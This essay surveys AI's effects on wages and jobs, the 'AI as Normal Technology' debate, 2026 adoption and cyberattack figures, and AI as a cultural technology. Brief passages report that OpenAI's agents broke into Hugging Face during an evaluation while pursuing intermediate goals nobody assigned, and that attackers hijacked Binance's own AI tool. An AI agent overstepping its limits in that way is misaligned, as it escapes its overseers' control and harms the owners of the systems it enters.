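In the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), a talk in Davos, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned leaders of an immigration crisis involving millions of AIs that need no visas. He expects these immigrants to bring benefits, such as AI doctors and teachers, but also to take jobs, change every country's culture and be loyal to a company or government abroad, most likely in China or the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir CEO Says AI to Make Large-Scale Immigration Obsolete* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, used AI to argue against human immigration at the same meeting. He said AI will displace so many jobs that countries will have little need for immigration.

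Human immigrants create jobs as well as take them, because they rent homes, buy groceries, start firms and pay taxes. If 100 newcomers earn $50,000 each, they have $5 million to spend, and much of it goes to local businesses that need staff. This is partly why immigration needn't lower wages. An AI instance doesn't rent a home, buy groceries, start a firm or pay taxes. If 100 AIs do the same work, the money goes to their owners, or to customers through lower prices.

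Owners and customers will spend some of that money too. *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accuses pessimists of the "lump-of-labor fallacy", the belief that the amount of work is fixed. ITIF expects people to spend the money they save on other things, such as personal trainers, which will create new jobs. But people will get those jobs only if AI can't do them more cheaply. ITIF thinks most work is too complex for AI, which is more plausible for plumbing than for office work.

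Another difference is that people stop immigrating when pay falls too low to be worth the move, while companies will keep adding AI workers as long as each one earns more than it costs to build and run. That cost could be far less than a person needs to live on, so the number of AIs could keep growing after wages had fallen too low to attract immigrants.

### Comparative advantage and the price of computing

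Amodei's "country of geniuses" suggests a trading partner, since its workers stay in the datacenter and export their work. In trade theory, even a country that is worse at making everything can gain from trade by specializing in goods where it has a comparative advantage, meaning it gives up less of other goods to make them than its partner would. The economics blogger Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people could therefore keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at all of them.

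Suppose an AI on a rented server can either write reports or teach lessons, and so can a person.

| Worker | Reports per hour | Lessons per hour | Reports given up per lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both teaching and writing reports. But if it teaches for one hour less and a person teaches for two hours more, the number of lessons stays the same. The AI writes 20 more reports and the person writes two fewer, a gain of 18. It therefore makes sense to leave the teaching to people.

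The wage is a different matter. If the server costs $40 an hour, an AI lesson costs $10, so a person who teaches two lessons an hour can't charge more than $20 for them. If the price of the server falls to $4, the most that person can earn is $2 an hour. People still have a comparative advantage in teaching, and they still have jobs. In general,

w ≤ c × h

where w is the hourly wage, c is the price of an hour of computing, and h is the number of hours the AI needs to do what a person does in one (here 0.5). The limit applies when customers don't care who does the work. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same objection to Smith's argument: no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above subsistence.

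Smith replies that computing will stay valuable because a richer society will want more of what AI does best. In his example, a given amount of computing produces $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor instead of an engineer would lose $1,000 of value, so the human should see the patient. The argument holds only while chips are too scarce to do both jobs. If a company can supply the same computing for $500, having AI see patients will be profitable too.

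Smith made this scarcity a condition of his argument. When he later reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he said in the introduction that it could be read as a case for some limit on datacenters, so that AI doesn't take the land and energy people need. He also acknowledged the example of horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but cars made it more profitable to put the land and human effort that horses required to other uses.

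How the two sides divide the gains from trade depends on who sets the price. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model AI as an input that a country imports from a foreign monopolist. The fees leave the country, and displaced workers crowd into other services, where they push down pay. Firms that adopt AI ignore these costs to everyone else, so the country as a whole can end up poorer. Athey and Scott Morton think the model may also approximate a country that has its own AI companies but where few people share in the profits.

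### Wages when AI can do every job

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) asks what would happen to wages if computing power kept growing and AI could do all work given enough of it. The paper distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't have to. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality may be supplementary.

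If only people did some kinds of bottleneck work, as comparative advantage seems to imply they should, that work couldn't expand and growth would stall. AI therefore does some of every kind of bottleneck work. People are then like a small country trading at prices set by a huge partner's costs. A worker in a job that AI also does earns exactly what the replacement computing would cost, which is the upper limit in the formula above. Supplementary workers earn less, because employers would automate their jobs if they charged more.

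Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of computing. Workers receive half of national income when computers supply another 100 units, but only 1% when computers supply 9,900, although their wages haven't changed. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of computing settles at a constant level, so wages stop rising with the economy and the labor share falls toward zero. Smith expected that value to keep rising, so he could imagine ever higher wages.

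Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as before, they would produce as much as they earned in the old economy. If markets already use everyone efficiently, the move can't raise total output, so the group must already have been producing and earning at least that much in the economy with AI. The argument covers total wages, so wages in some occupations can still fall. It also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. Otherwise people in the zone would have to compete with AI companies for land and energy.

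Restrepo measures the benefit of full automation to workers against an economy with no computing at all. In *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit "much less assured" when the starting point is today's partial automation. Simulations by Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason for that doubt. Automation raises wages at first, because it makes the economy more productive, but lowers them once it displaces enough labor. In the scenario where AI automates everything within five years, growth is ten times as fast as usual and wages collapse. In other scenarios, wages recover after firms have built enough machines to make labor scarce again.

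These bleak results for labor depend on AI replacing people in all essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if there is at least one essential physical task that machines can't do at any finite cost, human labor can remain necessary however much computing there is. People who do that task would be in the same position as the construction workers in the two-task economy, and their pay could rise along with output.

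Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually if chips are scarce, because firms would automate bit by bit. If chips are plentiful and firms are only waiting for AI to learn a task, pay in an occupation can drop abruptly when AI masters the last task in it.

### The labor share in Anthropic's extreme scenario

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where people still do all the physical work, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45.2%.

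| Income at the start of 2030 | Change compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Wage in cognitive jobs | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs | +33.6% |
| Total labor income | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +81.4% |

GDP is a third larger, so labor's 45% share is worth about as much as a 60% share would have been without AI. Workers as a group therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway, and owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain. Electricians and builders do well because their labor has become relatively scarce. Unemployment reaches 11.9% overall and 17.9% among cognitive workers. It could be higher, because the model assumes that somebody can afford to buy the extra output, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out.

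The effect on wages depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. In the main version of the model, AI raises the average wage by 9.7%. It lowers the wage by 9.2% if capital is hard to expand, and raises it by 30.1% if investors supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return. When capital is plentiful, its owners compete and their returns fall, so the gains go to workers. This is the opposite of Restrepo's long-run result because people in this model still do essential work that AI can't.

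Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI and still leave everyone else better off. But if AI replaced many workers while adding less to output, and capital were hard to expand, compensating the workers could take 84% of the gain in GDP.

### Retraining, adjustment aid and taxes

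Someone who thinks of AI as a wave of immigrants competing for certain jobs will probably want to retrain the people who hold those jobs. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) calls the evidence on traditional government retraining mixed, though short programs tied to particular employers and industries have raised incomes significantly. Retraining also requires an occupation that AI won't enter soon and workers who are willing to take it. Unemployed American managers and professionals take a job outside cognitive work only 10% of the time. Anthropic accepts that retraining and job matching may not restore full employment if AI becomes a general substitute for labor.

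Comparing AI to trade leads to proposals for adjustment aid like that given to workers who lose their jobs to imports. Economists often refer to the "China shock", in which Chinese competition accounted for 59.3% of American manufacturing job losses between 2001 and 2019, according to Fortune (2026). Consumers got cheaper goods, but many of the workers who lost their jobs got little compensation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that governments test wage insurance, which temporarily covers part of the loss when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Someone who went from $80,000 a year to $50,000 might receive half the difference for two years. American evidence suggests such insurance can pay for itself, because people return to work sooner, but results from Canada and Germany are less encouraging. Wage insurance would help little if wages kept falling toward the cost of computing,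 because the loss would be permanent.

If AI is capital, governments can tax its income or spread its ownership. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (Zhao, 2026) reports a September discussion at Harvard in which Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said that many countries tax mainly labor and might have to tax consumption instead if labor's share of income fell. He also discussed discouraging excessive adoption with a "token tax" on the text AI processes, which he compared to a carbon or tobacco tax. Such a tax could raise wages directly. In the teaching example, a tax of $10 per hour of computing would raise the most a person could charge from $20 to $25 an hour.

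A uniform tax makes sense for carbon dioxide because a ton does the same damage whatever its source. The comparison with AI is weak in this respect, because a token that replaces a bookkeeper would incur the same tax as one that helps a bookkeeper learn a new skill. Making AI more expensive can even hurt the workers it displaced. Athey and Scott Morton describe an industry where AI has replaced both skilled and unskilled workers, but most of the remaining jobs are unskilled. A higher price for AI shrinks the industry and eliminates some of those remaining jobs, which they call "double harm". A tax would at least keep the money in the country, unlike a foreign monopolist's fees.

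A tax on capital could also lower wages if it discouraged investment while people still did essential work, as in the version of Anthropic's scenario where capital is hard to expand. Broader ownership might avoid this. Anthropic proposes investment accounts for all working-age Americans, funded partly with shares in AI companies, and Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land. The accounts would take years to grow, so Anthropic wants to start them before many people lose their jobs. Waiting may also make political agreement harder. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power, and those owners would have less reason to share their income once they no longer needed workers.

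## Electricity and the view of AI as normal technology

The faster employers reorganize their work around AI, the less time governments have to prepare for lost jobs and lower wages. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this reorganization to take decades, as it did with electricity. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025.

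"AI as Normal Technology" counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and its co-author Arvind Narayanan expects AI to transform society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The paper uses the word "normal" to oppose the idea of AI as a separate species or an approaching superintelligence.

1. Description. Today's AI is a tool, and thinking of it as a humanlike mind does little to explain its effects on society.
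2. Prediction. Those effects will unfold over decades, and people and organizations will remain in control.
3. Prescription. Governments should treat AI like other powerful technologies. They should make society better able to withstand harm instead of trying to keep AI in a few hands.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends partly on the policies they recommend. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a June 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that society can control how fast AI's effects arrive by using laws and shared norms to keep people accountable for what AI does. If a country scrapped its rules for medical devices, AI might spread through its hospitals faster than they predict, even if they are right about what causes delay.

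### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's path into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, often while firms and laws change. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, presents examples from software, ways to measure progress and the obstacles at each stage.

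| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Capable models may still be unreliable |
| Adoption | People making simple apps | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and errors can be dangerous |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

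Crowding can hold back invention for decades, as it did when AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models. But Narayanan and Kapoor think the later stages would keep AI's effects gradual even if invention became arbitrarily fast.

Innovation is slow when mistakes can do serious damage. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a game does no damage. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. But that took over two decades because developers couldn't risk crashes.

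Adoption can look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users had used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. Hospitals also have good reason to be cautious. A tool from the software company Epic predicted sepsis well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an infection.

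Suppose, for illustration, that the four stages from invention to diffusion take 2, 3, 5 and 20 years, one after another. Making invention ten times as fast would save 1.8 of the 30 years, while halving the time for diffusion would save ten. Real stages overlap, but the thesis still depends mainly on whether AI can shorten its own diffusion.

### Why electric motors took 40 years to raise productivity

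New York and London had generating stations by the early 1880s. According to the History News Network, an observer in 1900 would still have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. In *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David put electricity's share of the power driving factory machinery at about 5% in 1899 and 50% around 1920. By 1930 the share was 80%, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025).

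A steam-powered factory usually had one huge engine, which turned shafts and belts that drove every machine. Builders stacked the floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. Managers had to put machines where a shaft could reach them, even if that meant moving work back and forth through the building.

Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else in place, which brought little benefit. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of production and stop one without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traced this change from 1880 to 1930 and concluded that the energy it saved mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same capital and labor.

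Factory owners waited partly because they didn't want to scrap working equipment. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* suggests they may also have struggled to imagine a factory designed around the new technology. Mains power also had to become cheaper and more reliable. New limits on immigration then pushed up wages, which gave owners more reason to hire skilled workers and give them the autonomy that electric motors allowed. Productivity in American manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station.

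Economists know this national pattern better than they know how much each cause contributed. The original records of the manufacturing census no longer exist, so there is little data on individual factories. *Gains from factory electrification* fills part of the gap with state reports on North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926.

David was writing when economists wondered why computers had not raised productivity, and he suggested that computers might require a reorganization similar to the one electricity had required. American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s. David later defended the parallel against skeptics who thought that electricity and computers had little in common. Still, two technologies are a small sample for predicting how AI will spread.

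### Whether AI can do the redesigning

Under Bartha's test, the comparison with electricity is sound only if the causes that delayed electricity's adoption will also delay AI's. The cost of scrapping old equipment delayed electricity but mostly won't delay AI. An office can run AI on the computers it already has, and a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

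AI has a problem similar to unreliable power. In a July 2026 talk, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan reported that the accuracy of AI agents had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. If people can't predict which tasks an agent will get wrong, they have to check all of its work.

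In the same talk, Narayanan compared the "drop-in" AI worker to the electric motor that factory owners put in place of a steam engine. One weakness of the comparison is that the motor by itself could save money only on power, whereas workers receive most of American income. A company that could replace employees with much cheaper AI might therefore save a great deal without reorganizing at all. So far, though, AI has not proved able to replace employees, even in Epoch AI's trials on its own office work.

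The hardest part of electrification was learning how to organize a factory around it. Firms in many industries had to experiment and change how they hired, trained and supervised workers. A motor couldn't help with any of this, but an AI can read a company's procedures, propose new ones and write the software to carry them out, so firms could find a good design much faster.

A hospital that wants AI to order tests has to decide who is liable for mistakes, retrain its staff and watch what happens to patients. A better plan reduces the number of failed attempts, but each attempt still takes as long. New firms can avoid some of this by organizing around AI from the start. Some investors already plan to buy dental and accounting practices and rebuild them this way, though Narayanan and Kapoor think this approach may turn out to be hype.

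Two critiques question how far the history applies to AI. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the blogger Scott Alexander and his coauthors point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. They think self-driving cars took decades because AI learned inefficiently from experience, and that future AI could learn more efficiently. This is a good reply when slow learning causes the delay, but not when the cause is a liability dispute or clinical trials that need thousands of patients and years of waiting.

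In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), Olivia Helens objects to comparing AI with electricity at all. She argues that earlier technologies complemented human thought, while AI does the thinking itself. She adds that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, not about AI. That is true, but AI's effects on society depend on both. Helens herself thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035.

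### Adoption and employment in 2026

The 2026 figures mostly fit the prediction of slow diffusion. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%.

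A quarter of businesses used AI within four years of ChatGPT's release, while electricity supplied only 5% of factory power in 1899, but these figures don't show that AI spread faster because they measure different things. A business counts as an AI user even if it uses AI for very little of its work, whereas David's figure for electricity is a share of all the power that factories used. The closer equivalent would be the share of work done with AI. Only light use of AI has spread quickly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

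There is little sign that AI is causing mass layoffs. New York requires companies that announce large layoffs to state whether AI was a reason. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had cited AI, for 46 of about 25,000 affected workers, according to AI as Normal Technology. These filings probably miss most of AI's effect on jobs, though, because firms tend to hire fewer people before they fire anyone, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge.

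A study they cite by Federal Reserve economists found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over five years, that slowdown would leave roughly 14% fewer engineering jobs than without AI. The estimate leaves out self-employed people, so some of the slowdown may reflect engineers who started businesses.

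### Open problems, AI-written code and the boldest adopters

Invention has been fast. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao et al., September 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners accepted that AI could solve major mathematical problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, followed in November. As recently as July, Narayanan had said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that people associate with great discoveries. He also said that AI does best where its results can be verified, and mathematical proofs can be verified.

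Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their thesis, because the thesis is about what happens after invention. This is consistent, but it means that critics may have to wait years for economic statistics to prove the thesis wrong.

"AI as Normal Technology" also makes two predictions that people can test sooner. One is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Helens wrote that evidence was already proving this false. Professional forecasters and bots tied in 2026, so the prediction holds for now.

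The other prediction is that AI won't meaningfully outperform people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Helens cites a study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in debates. People can change their opinion in a debate without harming their own interests, so the study doesn't test the prediction.

Alexander and his coauthors think the most aggressive users set the pace, so average adoption is the wrong thing to measure. They care most about adoption by AI companies, governments and militaries. They also cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital's involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Much of this disagreement is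 about what counts as serious use.

AI companies are the critics' best example. AI now writes most of the code at the leading ones, and Helens puts the share at about 90% for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that you can infer almost nothing from this share about how many programmers a company needs. In a study of 100,000 developers, AI agents increased the amount of code written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%. People still had to decide what to build, check the code and take responsibility for it.

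A 30% increase is still substantial, and faster programming at AI companies can lead to better AI. METR's November finding of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that this has begun. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that important human work remains. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents could do the engineering but struggled with critical parts of the research. Two papers are a small sample, and AI has kept improving since July.

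AI companies face little regulation and understand AI unusually well, so their experience is a poor guide to how fast hospitals or banks will adopt it. Their experience is more relevant to recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI companies achieve it. But they doubt it would produce superintelligence, because AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design.

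### Extraordinary intervention or resilience

People can accept this account of the economy and still reject its conclusions about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) wrote in May that the thesis seemed to fit much of the evidence. GDP growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But Thompson thought AI's dangers were abnormal, because models develop abilities that their developers don't foresee. He concluded that governments might need "extraordinary" rules to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

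Narayanan and Kapoor answered the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They conceded that an attacker can do harm without the slow work of reorganizing a company. Slow diffusion therefore supports their economic prediction but does not protect against misuse. Their safety argument depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well society prepares.

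They identify three marks of an extraordinary intervention.

1. It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen.
2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals might misuse.
3. It bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders.

They think a policy needs a stronger justification the more of these marks it has, and they consider American export controls on chips a modest intervention. They object mainly to nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, and AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Governments would have to keep adding restrictions, perhaps on publishing research or even on where researchers may travel. If someone then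 leaked a model or found a cheaper way to train one, a society that had relied on these restrictions would have little other protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms spread across the early internet, companies improved their software, paid people to report flaws and patched systems faster, and nobody restricted access to computers. The US government did restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, but it later withdrew most of the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor want to defend against biological attacks with better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

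They admit that the United States has invested too little in resilience, because resilience requires many agencies and organizations to cooperate. This weakens their argument, since a government that can't organize help for its hospitals may have to choose between restricting models and doing very little. Even a few months' delay could also be useful, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

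The two approaches conflict most directly over open models. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor recommended cautiously promoting them, partly so that defenders everywhere could use powerful AI. They acknowledged that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They also wrote that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so defenses that begin when a company releases a product would have come too late.

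### The cyberattacks of fall 2026

Attacks by people using AI rose sharply a few months after this exchange. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop, November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (*Double Trouble*, Nippon.com, November 2026). The October rate was about eight times the earlier one, though investigators only suspect AI in many of the cases. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*, Newsweek, December 2026).

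The British agency's findings partly support the case for resilience. It judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attackers used cheap open models or bought illicitly resold access to other models. Governments can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, but companies can do more to stop the resale of access, which is a much milder restriction than banning open models.

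Adopting AI can also create weaknesses. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*, November 2026), partly by hijacking one of the company's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal considered the hijacking the only new element and told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, November 2026).

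The rise in attacks also shows that slow diffusion makes resilience harder to achieve. Schools, hospitals and small businesses have to adopt good security practices, but limited training, tight budgets and habit slow this just as they slow the use of AI. Attackers face few of these obstacles. Delaying the release of a dangerous model by a few months could protect a bank that can fix its systems in weeks, but it would do little for a hospital that needs years, unless a government or software company did much of the work for it.

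## Libraries, markets and bureaucracies: AI as a cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare AI with print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies rather than with electricity, because a motor doesn't carry anyone's ideas. Henry Farrell is a political scientist, Alison Gopnik a psychologist, Cosma Shalizi a statistician and James Evans a sociologist. They think large models, such as those behind chatbots, give people a new way to use what others have learned, and that it is a mistake to see the models as developing minds.

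Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass between people, as writing and sound recording did. Social technologies, such as markets and bureaucracies, coordinate large numbers of people who mostly don't know one another. The argument that large models are both cultural and social technologies has five premises.

1. People depend on what others have learned. Writing, print and internet search gave them access to more of it, and institutions helped them act on it together.
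2. Institutions work by simplifying. A baker doesn't have to know about a drought abroad, only that the price of wheat has gone up. Election results and GDP figures also leave out most of what they summarize.
3. Large models summarize too. Developers train them on text that people wrote, and from it the models estimate which words are likely to come next. Thousands of workers then rate the answers, and users add their own knowledge when they write prompts.
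4. Models can also reorganize what they summarize, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. A library catalog can't do that.
5. Models lack the abilities of an intelligent agent. People perceive and act on a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and invent new goals. Language models have no conception of truth and falsity, and more data and computing power won't change this.

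On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. The chatbot seems like a person because people have always used characters, from Hercules to Peter Rabbit, to pass on information.

The first four premises support the comparison with institutions, but only the fifth supports the claim that models aren't minds. The fifth premise is about the models of early 2025, and Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle have the abilities those models lack. They think calling AI a cultural technology implies a larger potential impact and don't mean it to belittle AI, since print, another cultural technology, helped bring about the French Revolution.

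### Stochastic parrots

An earlier paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), argued that language models have no access to meaning. It reasoned that language pairs form, such as a string of letters, with meaning, and that the training data contain only form. On this view, readers supply the meaning when they interpret the output, and the text reflects no intention to communicate and no "model of the world". Farrell and colleagues don't need such a strong claim, because a model could understand some of what it summarizes and still work as a cultural technology.

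In a later interview, *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Emily Bender answered the objection that models often produce new text. She said the word "stochastic" in "stochastic parrot" already allows for this, since it means that the model parrots its data back randomly, according to probabilities, rather than word for word. She also thinks it is better to base the metaphor on the verb "to parrot" than on the bird, which undoubtedly has an inner life.

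Her reply makes the claim harder to test, because if new sentences also count as parroting, no amount of new text can refute it. A better test is whether a model follows the meaning of its instructions when familiar word patterns point the other way. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tried this by describing invented languages with rare or unknown combinations of features. The models' answers moved in the direction the descriptions implied, and some exactly matched the answer key for a complex translation. Results varied between models, but this is good evidence that at least some of them can get beyond surface patterns.

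Language models still reuse a lot of their training data. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) counts text as novel only if it doesn't reproduce the meaning of something in that data. By that standard, the two models it covers drew on their data over much longer passages than earlier research had found, and how much they reused depended on the task.

### What the Riemann proof refutes

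On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a group of independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers and announced the next day that all the steps were valid.

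Claude can't have retrieved this proof from its training data, because nobody had one. It also can't have produced it just by writing plausible-looking lines. If each line independently had a 99.9999% chance of being valid, the chance that all 17 million were valid would be about one in 24 million. Claude could presumably use Lean's error messages to repair bad lines, which would improve those odds a great deal. But Lean only checks whether each step is valid, not which of the countless valid steps lead toward the theorem.

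Alpöge's involvement makes the proof weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone. But there are other cases, such as an OpenAI model disproving the unit distance conjecture, a famous 80-year-old geometry problem, in May, according to *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026). That essay, from August, three months before the proof, still described AI as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" and mentioned an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

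These results refute the claim that models "only recombine" if it means that models can only reword what people already know. The claim is true in a looser sense, because every proof combines known axioms and rules of inference, but that applies to human proofs too.

OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, said last summer that the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics. A proof of an old conjecture doesn't show that AI can do so now. It also doesn't settle whether Claude understands what it proved. An essay in Boston Review points out that philosophers who study mathematical understanding disagree about what such understanding is.

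The library comparison is the weakest at explaining how AI could discover something new, since a library holds only what somebody has written. The market comparison is better, because a price can reveal a shortage that no single trader knows about. Farrell and colleagues had also allowed for discovery when they wrote in 2025 that large models might find patterns "invisible to any particular human".

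The proof is a strange way of passing on knowledge, because mathematicians can now rely on the Riemann hypothesis but can't learn from the proof why it is true. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The mathematician Collas (2026) thinks the pressing questions are institutional, such as who can check AI companies' claims and whether anyone will keep paying for the work that gives mathematicians a shared understanding. Farrell and colleagues wanted people to ask questions like these, even though their description of the models was too narrow.

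### Agents that work for days

AI agents test the fifth premise more directly. An agent fixing a bug reads the program, runs a test, sees it fail, forms a new guess about the cause and tries again. Agents often do this on tasks that would take a person a day or more. They are perceiving a changing environment, acting on it and revising their picture of it, even if the environment is only a computer system, so this part of the premise no longer holds.

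Inventing new goals is a less clear case. People usually set an agent's task, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently adopted intermediate goals that nobody had assigned. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while its objectives and limits still come from people. The term is useful because it describes what a system does without implying human motives or moral responsibility, but it fits less well when an agent ignores those limits.

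An AI can be an agent and still have the social effects of an institution. Companies and governments are social technologies, and they also make plans, own property and sue one another. Farrell and colleagues could reply that a government acts only through the people in it. That has always been true, but an office staffed by AI agents might keep working without any people.

### The case against a bureaucracy without people

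Some people want such an office. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi discuss a proposal for a "single, vast, AGI system" that could carry out all of a bureaucracy's tasks, although its authors accept that it might reduce individual liberty. Farrell and Shalizi also describe a conversation with someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US government. When one of the two researchers asked whether firing so many experts would endanger national security, the person replied that it wouldn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and make most of those jobs unnecessary.

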